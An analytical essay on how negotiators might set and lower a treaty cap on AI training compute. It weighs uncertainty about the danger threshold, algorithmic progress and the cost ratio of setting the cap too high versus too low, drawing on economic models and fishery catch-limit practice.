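The best cap falls below the largest model already trained only if the remaining chance that danger has begun exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r at 10, the negotiators have to be about 58% sure that they would have noticed the danger to keep the cap at or above that model, and with r at 100 they have to be 96% sure. So people can want a cap below today's largest models without believing that those models are dangerous. MIRI, for example, proposes a cap far below the frontier, although it thinks current frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense".

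### What developers have found

The 26.7 figure is an assumption, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. A comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from MIRI, puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 26.3. If the largest runs then kept growing fivefold a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they would have reached about 27.3 by the second half of 2026. They may have grown more slowly, because according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, models recently improved without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 took about a fifth as much as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed similarly. With r at 100, the cap is so close to the safe level that negotiators would need the developers' actual figures.

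Whether runs of that size have been safe depends on what counts as dangerous. Some developers have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares them. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model is at the High level if it removes the bottlenecks to larger-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

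OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026 but kept those for chemical and biological weapons. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

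These findings are weaker evidence than they look. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies set their thresholds with little justification and often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check.

Someone who mainly fears superintelligence can accept all of this and still think that danger has not begun. But for someone who considers a model at OpenAI's Critical level unacceptable even with safeguards, X is at or below the compute that Astra took. Suppose this was 27.5. The negotiators should then delete the part of the distribution above 27.5, which lowers the best cap from 24.5 to 24.0 if r is 100 and from 26.0 to 25.3 if r is 10. This change is small compared with the rise of more than two orders of magnitude when everyone was sure that 26.7 was safe, because a cap as low as 24.5 already allows for the possibility that danger begins well below 27.5.

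### Harm that comes late

A model may also be dangerous for years without anyone noticing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to do catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless now. A year of harmless use is weak evidence of safety by that standard, because developers keep improving post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, and anyone with a copy of an old model can apply the new methods to it.

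No one can reliably eliminate a trained model, either. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A government could delete a model and still be unable to prove to other governments that no copy remained.

If danger had a 50% chance of coming to light in each year of use, d would be 50% after one year and 75% after two. It would take more than four and a half years to reach the 96% that negotiators need when r is 100. By then, better algorithms would have changed what developers could do with the same compute.

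### How fast the required compute falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate of this change. It uses the same scaling law as Barnett and Besiroglu, but lets each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and fits the yearly gains to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a fall of about threefold a year.

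The estimate covers only the main training run. Ho and colleagues warn against extending it over many years, because it implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023 and their data contain no direct example of a gain that large.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more broadly. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

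C = k·log F + b

In this section, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

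The result depends heavily on k, because the less extra compute helps, the more of the improvement better algorithms must explain. The estimate is about fivefold a year from the first Llama generation, about fourfold from the second and twentyfold from the third. With confidence intervals included, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

MIRI got a much higher figure with a more direct method. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it measured how fast the least compute used to reach that level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by judgment was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expects about a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

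As a check, MIRI compared two models that Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. It also used many more words to reach its answers, so it cost more to run despite being smaller. Some of the apparent saving in training compute therefore came from using more compute on each answer.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 2025 benchmark study, made this objection in the discussion of MIRI's analysis, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. He first suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the result, but withdrew the claim when MIRI removed them and still got a median of 16. He agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year for one benchmark level.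 He and MIRI disagreed more about the method than about the likely figure.

Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Its newsletter calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

### Which rate matters for the cap

MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to repeat an existing result. Catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. If no dangerous system exists yet, negotiators need the slower frontier rate, because developers have none to imitate.

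If a model above the cap is already dangerous, the catch-up rate determines how long the cap keeps others from matching it. Suppose the model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the cap is 10^24.5 FLOP. A developer who stays under the cap could match the model after about five years if the required compute falls threefold a year, after two and a half years if it falls tenfold, and after less than two if it falls twentyfold.

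A cap might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and a twenty-sixth in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the saving is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that saving came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On this account, much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few good ideas, and it would slow if a cap stopped developers from scaling up.

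However, the largest experiments behind that figure used about five orders of magnitude less compute than 10²³ FLOP. Better training data probably also explains much of the progress, and it may help small models as much as large ones. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter but neither fully accounts for the numbers. A treaty based on the assumption that the cap will slow algorithmic progress would rest on a weak result.

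### What happens to a cap that stays put

If the compute needed for every ability falls by the same factor, the whole distribution for X slides down while its shape stays the same. A fixed cap then moves up through the distribution. These are the chances of overshoot for a cap that starts at 24.5, the best cap in the illustrative distribution when r is 100:

| Yearly fall in required compute | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
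|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 23% |
| 6-fold | 1% | 3.5% | 10% | 60% |
| 10-fold | 1% | 4.8% | 16% | 84% |
| 20-fold | 1% | 7.2% | 28% | 98% |

A cap just above a proven safe level goes out of date even faster. For a cap at 26.74, the chance of overshoot rises from 1% to 13% after one year if the required compute falls threefold, and to 30% if it falls tenfold. The hazard rate is high there, so a small downward shift in the estimate raises the chance of overshoot a lot.

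Better algorithms also limit how long a safe model counts as evidence. If the compute required for a given capability falls twentyfold a year, what developers can do today with 10^26.7 FLOP will take 10^25.4 in a year and 10^24.1 in two. MIRI expects an agreement to take one to two years to come into force. Someone who trusts MIRI's rate and thinks every existing model is safe would therefore want a cap of about 10^24.1 FLOP if the treaty began in two years, which is close to the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft.

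A cap on training compute stops only part of the growth in what developers can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware, more spending and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by about ten each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. By those figures, a cap would stop the fourfold growth, but better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about two and a half each year.

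### Improvements that a training cap misses

Post-training can add a lot of ability for little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would allow. It also cites Davidson and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that single improvements in post-training were usually equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A tenfold gain has the same effect as raising the cap tenfold. MIRI's draft therefore has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which also applies to models that developers trained before the agreement.

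Developers can also get more from a model by running it for longer. Barnett says that if this produced dangerous abilities, governments might have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. He adds that running models this way might need so much compute that only large computing centres, which the treaty would already monitor, could do it.

Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. The rest comes from competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates, giving the most weight to running costs, and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

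These figures are close to the threefold estimate for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that all imply halving times of six to eight months. The agreement among those sources is weak support for any one rate, because one measures the compute for training a model to predict text, another measures the cost of running a model, and the third is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

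Distributed training, in which developers split one run among many sites, doesn't change X, but it makes it easier to train above the cap in secret. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, unmonitored. One 16-chip cluster would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but sixty of them working together with no loss of speed would need about twelve. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run would create. The chance of overshoot depends on the largest run anyone can actually carry out, so if people can evade the cap, it is in effect higher.

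### How to keep the cap at the right quantile

The simplest answer is to lower the cap on a schedule. To keep the chance of overshoot constant, the cap after t years should be

T(t) = T(0) − g·t

where g is the yearly fall in the required compute, in orders of magnitude. It is 0.48 for a threefold fall, 1 for tenfold and 1.3 for twentyfold. From 24.5, the cap would fall to 22.1 after five years at the threefold rate and to 19.5 at the tenfold rate.

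That schedule can't last long. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. At the tenfold rate, the cap would reach that threshold in two and a half years. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the cap further. Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 corresponds to a bell curve for g with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.55. If g is independent of X, the best cap for r = 100 is

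T(t) = 28 − t − 2.33·√(1.5² + (0.55·t)²)

This gives 23.3 after one year, 21.7 after two and 15.7 after five. If the negotiators were sure of the tenfold rate, the caps would be 23.5, 22.5 and 19.5. Uncertainty about the rate hardly matters over one year but makes a five-year schedule far too strict, so the treaty should set the cap one year at a time, with progress measured before each revision. Each cap should be calculated for the end of its year, because at the tenfold rate a cap with a 1% chance of overshoot in January has nearly a 5% chance by December.

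The other approach is to slow progress in algorithms. MIRI's draft restricts research that would make training more efficient, and inspectors would check that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only algorithms from before the agreement. If such rules cut the yearly improvement from tenfold to 1.5-fold, a cap of 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP would have to fall only to 10²³·⁶ after five years, instead of 10¹⁹·⁵. People would lose any benefits of the forbidden research, but developers could keep training models with compute close to the original cap.

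Research is harder to inspect than chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might be feasible because few people can currently advance the frontier. But a country that won't let inspectors into its military computing centres may also refuse to let them check for a secret research programme, even if it has none. MIRI acknowledges that its draft relies on a gamble that illicit research would not bring the danger point below 10²² FLOP.

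AI systems that do research would make both approaches harder. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research while the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI systems stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks and becomes more efficient, both quickly enough. This happened in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating that figure as a probability because his inputs come from noisy historical data. The model also leaves out the need for larger training runs, which Epoch AI thinks could slow progress considerably. Still, a training cap would not limit the compute for running AI researchers, so a schedule based on past rates could lower the cap too slowly. The treaty would need a way to lower the cap between yearly revisions.

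## What a cap costs when it is too low and when it is too high

The quantile rule also needs the cost ratio r, which nobody seems to have estimated. Economists and philosophers have instead asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the possible benefits of advanced AI, and their answers range from under 2% to 97%. These figures cover the development of advanced AI as a whole, so negotiators would have to convert them into costs per order of magnitude of training compute.

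### Turning a total into a cost ratio

Training compute has recently grown tenfold about every 1.4 years. Suppose governments lift the cap once somebody knows how to train larger models safely. If growth then resumes at that pace, a cap set ten times lower delays every later level of compute by about 1.4 years. The delay could be shorter, because developers who kept buying chips in the meantime could catch up faster, or longer, if governments never lift the cap.

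Now suppose, purely for illustration, that each order of magnitude of overshoot adds 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Let V be the value of everything extinction would destroy. Overshoot then costs 0.1V per order of magnitude. If a year's delay costs 2% of V, undershoot costs 1.4 × 0.02V, or about 0.029V, and

r = 0.1/0.029 ≈ 3.5

The critical fractile is 22%, which puts the cap at 26.9 in the illustrative distribution. If a year's delay costs only 0.01% of V, r is about 700 and the fractile is 0.14%. The cap is then 23.5, which allows about 2,000 times less compute.

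V cancels out, so nobody has to estimate the value of the future. The two remaining numbers are the share of V that people lose by waiting a year and the extinction risk that an order of magnitude of overshoot adds. The published models are mostly useful for estimating the first.

### What a year's delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit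 would be 33%.

A limit of 97% seems to call for a very high cap. But it compares now with never, while governments that set a cap are mostly choosing between now and later, and much less depends on that. In Bostrom's model, a year of waiting costs people the difference between the two death rates:

1/40 − 1/1,400 ≈ 2.4% of V

If each order of magnitude of compute adds 10 points of risk, r is 2.9 and the fractile is 26%. Discounting future years of life doesn't change the 2.4% by itself, but a 3% discount rate raises it to 4.0% if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. For somebody with ten years to live, however, a year's delay loses about 10% of V, so r is 0.7 and the best cap is above the median. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch.

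He then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. The best time to launch is when the benefit of the risk reduction from another year of research is about equal to the harm from another year of deaths. In the forum version of Bostrom's paper, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is eight months for a starting risk of 20%, 9.4 years for 50%, and 13.8 years for 80%. If research halves the risk every year, the waits for 50% and 80% fall to 3.9 and 4.6 years.

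Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until they can build it, then pausing for some months or a few years before wide release. This is a reason not to set a cap far below the danger point, but only if developers can keep a finished superintelligence contained while they study it. MIRI wants a limit on training because it doubts they can.

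A more basic problem with using 2.4% for a cap is that Bostrom's gains come from superintelligence, which probably lies above X for anyone who worries about losing control. Undershoot withholds only the models below X, and these might improve medicine without abolishing ageing. If they led to 20 extra years of life, a year's delay would lose about 0.8% of V, r would be 8.4 and the fractile would be 11%. So 2.4% is better read as a high estimate for people now alive, unless a low cap also delays the day when somebody can build superintelligence safely.

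Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom is more guarded than that suggests. He asks readers not to fixate on the numbers, says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and concedes that people care about things his model leaves out, such as their grandchildren and later generations.

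### What economic growth is worth against extinction

Growth alone is worth much less than centuries of extra life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones first considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year for as long as people use it, but also brings a constant yearly chance of ending the world. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A year of using the AI makes people permanently 10% richer, which is worth a sixth of 10%, or 1.7%, of what extinction would destroy. People should therefore start using the AI if the yearly risk is 1%, but never if it is 2%.

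How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With an extinction risk of 1% a year and γ at 1, Jones finds that people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer with a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

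His fuller model is closer to the choice about a cap, because the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI. People can adopt AI permanently at the price of a single immediate risk of extinction. Jones reports the largest risk worth taking. His formulas also give the cost of waiting a year, if one compares adopting AI now with adopting it a year later:

| What AI does | γ | Largest risk worth taking | Cost of a year's delay, as a share of V | r at 10 points per order of magnitude | Critical fractile |
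|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rises to 10% | 1.01 | 35% | 0.71% | 10 | 9% |
| Growth rises to 10% | 2 | 4.9% | 0.20% | 36 | 2.7% |
| Growth rises to 10% | 3 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 62 | 1.6% |
| The death rate also halves | 1.01 | 57% | 1.1% | 6 | 14% |
| The death rate also halves | 2 | 29% | 0.65% | 11 | 9% |
| The death rate also halves | 3 | 26.5% | 0.59% | 12 | 8% |

The largest acceptable risk varies thirtyfold in this table, while the loss from a year's delay varies tenfold. Under the illustrative distribution, the caps range from 24.8 to 26.4. People who disagree strongly about whether AI is worth the risk may therefore disagree much less about where to set a cap.

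With γ at 2, even an AI that immediately delivered infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has an upper limit. A lower death rate makes far more difference. Jones points out that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, so the gain from longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's first model. Allowing for 2% growth without AI shortened the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another it meant that people should never use the AI. Houlden also tried a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% a year while the AI is in use. The pause helped only if extra consumption loses its value slowly, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. The best case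 gained 3.27% of all future welfare, while the losses elsewhere were around 0.4%. Those losses are net of the safety gained, so they understate what half a year of delay costs by itself. (Houlden reported in 2025 that a separate table, on the best length of pause, contained a coding error, and that corrected code finds pauses worthwhile in some cases.)

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times a person's yearly consumption, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1.8 years of consumption. In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal amount to spend is then 15.8% of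 GDP every year for ten years. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a death rate of about 0.3%.

These values give a second way to calculate r. Ten percentage points of extinction risk cost the average person 18 years of consumption. If the withheld models would make everybody 10% richer and the cap delays this by 1.4 years, people lose 0.14 years of consumption, and r is about 126. If the models would make everybody twice as rich, r is about 13. These ratios are higher than most in the table because here the cap delays a single gain. When AI keeps raising the growth rate, people who start a year late stay poorer than they would have been.

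The loss from undershoot also depends on what developers do with the chips that a cap frees. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Slowing capability research delays both better models and the compute that the research releases when it ends. If that compute can't serve customers anyway, the delay does them little harm. Gan doesn't model a training cap, but a cap might free some research compute immediately. Customers would then get more service from existing models while they waited for better ones, and b, the cost of undershoot, would be lower than the growth models imply.

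A strict cap also has less direct drawbacks. Developers might evade it in secret programmes or less careful countries, and safety researchers would lose the chance to study stronger models. Chips and better algorithms could also pile up under the cap and make progress explosive once governments lift it.

### Why future generations change the ratio

V is much larger for someone who counts everyone who might ever live, while a year's delay loses about as much as before. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, each as good as the next. Waiting a year for a better life then loses at most one year of improvement out of 10,000, or 0.01% of V, the low figure in the first example. If humanity would last a million years, the share is 0.0001%, r is about 70,000 and the cap is 21.7. Bostrom says he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they reduce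 extinction risk. His 2026 paper sets the view aside.

Most of the gap between an r of 3.5 and an r of 700 therefore comes from an ethical difference. Two negotiators could agree on every fact about AI and still want caps that differ by a factor of more than 1,000, because one counts only people alive now and the other also counts their descendants.

But counting future generations doesn't always make the cost of delay tiny. If there is some other yearly risk of extinction, say 0.1% from nuclear war or engineered diseases, and the withheld models would remove it, then each year of waiting loses at least 0.1% of V, however long the future might be. With 10 points per order of magnitude, r is then at most about 70 and the fractile at least 1.4%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI against background risk in this way. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of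 a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. The argument depends on the models below X reducing the other risks, but they could also increase them, for example by helping people design pathogens.

Whether caring about the distant future supports a low cap depends partly on whether a late start has permanent effects. In Jones's 2023 model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, putting more weight on the future lowers the largest risk worth taking from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and a year's delay leaves every later generation about half a percent smaller. That delay reduces V by 0.5%, which makes r 14. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the loss is 0.08% and r is 89. If the population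 would eventually settle at a fixed size anyway, the permanent loss disappears and the loss from a year's delay is tiny again.

Governments may be unable to base a cap on the interests of all future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that the argument from future generations would justify reducing extinction risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and Jones's 2025 figures, which give future generations no weight, support that view. For a cap, ordinary analysis would put r between 3 and 130 if setting the cap ten times too high adds 10 percentage points of risk.

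The ethical gap also shrinks if the danger is something other than extinction. Suppose overshoot led to a pathogen that killed 1% of people, after which the world recovered. Both the deaths and the delay would then fall on people now alive, so somebody who counts future generations would get nearly the same ratio as somebody who doesn't. The disagreement about r mainly concerns catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. Jones says his model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everybody dies, and that many people would judge the second much worse.

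### How much danger one order of magnitude adds

The figure of 10 points of risk per order of magnitude is invented, and there is hardly any evidence to replace it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That estimate covers all of AI development and already includes the chance that nothing dangerous ever happens. The rule requires the risk people face if the cap is already above X.

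A researcher could get from one to the other in two steps. Say she puts the total risk at 10% and thinks there is an even chance that, without a cap, developers would exceed X by about two orders of magnitude before anyone stopped them. If all the risk comes from those cases, the risk in them is 20%, or 10 points per order of magnitude. Somebody who thinks that a superintelligent system would almost certainly kill everyone would use 50 points or more, and somebody who expects developers to notice and contain most failures might use 2. These are the fractiles for each combination:

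| Cost of a year's delay, as a share of V | 2 points per order | 10 points per order | 50 points per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (Bostrom's death rates) | 63% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.2% (Jones, faster growth only, γ = 2) | 12% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% (a 10,000-year future) | 0.7% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

The 63% in the top row puts the best cap above the median estimate of the danger point, so the usual assumption that overshoot is the worse mistake can fail. It fails for people who count only the present generation, expect AI to extend their lives enormously and think each step past X adds little risk. The risk can't keep rising at a constant rate forever, since it can't exceed 100%, and a catastrophe with a fixed cost needs the hazard condition instead.

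### When the ratio is itself uncertain

Few negotiators would be confident about any single cell of that table. Suppose they think r is either 10 or 1,000, with equal chances, because they know what undershoot costs but not what overshoot costs. In units of b, overshoot costs 10 or 1,000 per order of magnitude, which averages 505. Only the average matters for the expected loss, so the best cap has

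F(T) = 1/(1 + 505) ≈ 0.2%

In the illustrative distribution, this is 23.7, close to the 23.4 that would be best if r were certainly 1,000.

Averaging the two fractiles instead (9.1% and 0.1%) gives 4.6% and a cap of 25.5. That cap has an expected loss of about 17 units of b, compared with 5 for the cap of 23.7, because it does much worse if r turns out to be 1,000 and only slightly better if r turns out to be 10.

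The general rule is to divide the expected cost of overshoot by the expected cost of undershoot, so it matters which of the two is uncertain. Suppose the negotiators know the harm from overshoot, and r is 10 or 1,000 because undershoot costs either a tenth or a thousandth as much. The average cost of undershoot is then 0.0505 of the harm from overshoot, r is about 20, and the fractile is 4.8%. The same two values of r, with the same chances, lead to caps 1.8 orders of magnitude apart. (Both calculations suppose that the costs have nothing to do with where X is. If overshoot would be worse in the worlds where danger begins early, the negotiators should use its average cost in those worlds, and the cap is lower.)

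This becomes awkward when the uncertainty is ethical. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a view on which a year's delay loses 2% of V and a view on which it loses 0.01%. If V is worth the same on both views, the average loss from a year's delay is 1% of V, r is about 7, the fractile is 13% and the cap is 26.3. But V is larger on the second view because it includes more people. If a year's delay is equally bad on both views, the future is worth 200 times as much on the second, the average r is about 350, the fractile is 0.28% and the cap is 23.9.

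Jones's 2025 model favours the lower cap. It adds the value of future generations' welfare to that of the present generation's remaining lives and leaves the cost of spending money today unchanged. On this approach, even someone who mostly doubts the long-term view will choose a cap close to the one it implies. If they give that view only a 10% chance of being right, the average r is 73 and the fractile is 1.3%. Someone who thinks this gives the long-term view too much influence can instead give V the same value on both views, but no fact about AI shows which comparison is correct.

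The same averaging breaks down if the loss from overshoot has no upper bound. Even a small credence in that loss can make the expected cost infinite, in which case the best quantile is zero, which bans all training. Something similar happens in Jones's 2023 model when AI doesn't reduce the death rate. As the discount on the future disappears, the largest risk worth taking falls to zero, even for infinite consumption. But if well-being has no ceiling, he finds that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result he calls unappealing. An infinite value on either side determines the answer whatever we believe about X, so the rule is useful only to people willing to put finite limits on both costs.

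## How regulators and test subjects set limits under unequal costs

Fishery managers and water regulators routinely set limits below a danger point they can't locate, as negotiators of a compute cap would, and climate scientists calculate similar limits for governments. They only decide how large a chance of overshoot to accept, so they don't have to settle the value of future generations first. At the best cap, the odds against overshoot equal the cost ratio r, so accepting a 20% chance of overshoot implies an r of 4, even if nobody thought about costs in those terms.

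### Fishing quotas

In 2006 the US Congress required annual catch limits low enough to prevent overfishing, which means killing fish faster than the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. Scientists have to estimate both that rate and the number of fish, so they are unsure how large a catch would amount to overfishing.

Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, turned this uncertainty into a quota. They built on Prager, Porch and colleagues (2003), in *Targets and Limits for Management of Fisheries*, who had derived a target from an uncertain limit and a chosen probability of exceeding it. Managers first choose P*, the chance of overfishing they will accept in any one year. A computer then does the rest:

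1. It creates many simulated copies of the stock, which differ in the number and ages of the fish because nobody knows the true state.
2. It tries a quota and gives each copy a slightly different catch, because boats never land exactly the quota.
3. It calculates the fishing rate in each copy and compares these rates with the probability distribution for the limit. This gives the chance of overfishing.
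4. It adjusts the quota until that chance equals P*.
5. It moves every copy forward a year and starts again, until scientists next assess the stock.

Suppose the catch at which overfishing begins has a median of 1,000 tonnes, and its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If managers can control the catch exactly, a P* of 40% gives a quota of 881 tonnes and a P* of 10% gives 527 tonnes.

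Shertzer and colleagues tried the method on gag, a grouper from the waters off the southeastern United States, using values of P* from 5% to 30% and 10,000 simulated copies of the stock. A higher P* generally allowed a larger catch, but the gap narrowed over the years because the stock recovered faster when managers took less risk, and a bigger stock supports a bigger catch. A cautious fishery therefore regains some of the catch it gives up. A compute cap that is too low has no similar benefit, apart from whatever safety researchers learn in the meantime.

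The regional councils that manage US fisheries choose their own risk policies. The federal guidelines, in *National Standards* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations), suggest basing the policy on a probability of at least 50% that the permitted catch will not cause overfishing. A council may use another suitable method, and it may weigh the economic, social and ecological trade-offs of taking more or less risk. The highest P* allowed under the suggested approach, 50%, implies an r of 1, so overfishing always counts as at least as bad as fishing too little.

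The Mid-Atlantic council has stayed near that boundary. For a healthy stock, its 2011 policy accepted a 40% chance of overfishing. NMFS's *Omnibus Framework Adjustment To Modify the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council’s Risk Policy* (2020), a proposal from the National Marine Fisheries Service, raised the figure to 45% for a stock at its target size and to 49% for one at least half as large again. Below the target, the accepted chance falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the stock is a tenth of its target size. The table gives the ratios that these figures imply:

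| Stock size, relative to target | P* from 2011 | Implied r | P* from 2020 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 1.5 | 49% | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 1.5 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 20% | 4 | 22.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.28 | 8% | 11.5 | 9% | 10 |

The council considered costs when it set these numbers, though it did not derive them from a cost ratio. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Risk Policy Framework* explains that the change allows more risk and greater economic benefit when stocks are large. Before the council voted, *Fine-tuning the ABC control rule for Mid-Atlantic fisheries* (Wiedenmann, 2019) simulated eight versions of the policy for scup, summer flounder and butterfish, and compared the catches they would allow, the risk of overfishing and the risk of driving a stock down to a low level. A small stock has less room for a mistake, so it makes sense that the implied r rises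 as the stock shrinks.

P* also differs from the chance of overshoot under a compute cap because it applies to each year separately. Shertzer and colleagues note that if the years are independent, the chance of overfishing at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − P*)^T. Over five years, that chance is 41% with P* at 10% and 92% with P* at 40%. X is one unknown number, so if algorithms didn't change, a cap with a 1% chance of being too high this year would have the same 1% chance over five years. According to *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach*, P* alone doesn't describe all the risks of a policy.

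Fishery managers can accept a P* near 50% because they can correct their mistakes, whereas a treaty on training compute would have no such remedy for a dangerous training run. Under the guidelines, if the catch exceeds the annual limit, the council must correct the cause as soon as possible, along with any harm to the stock once known. If a depleted stock is recovering under a rebuilding plan, the council should normally subtract the whole excess from the next year's limit. If the catch exceeds the limit more than once in four years, the council should review the system.

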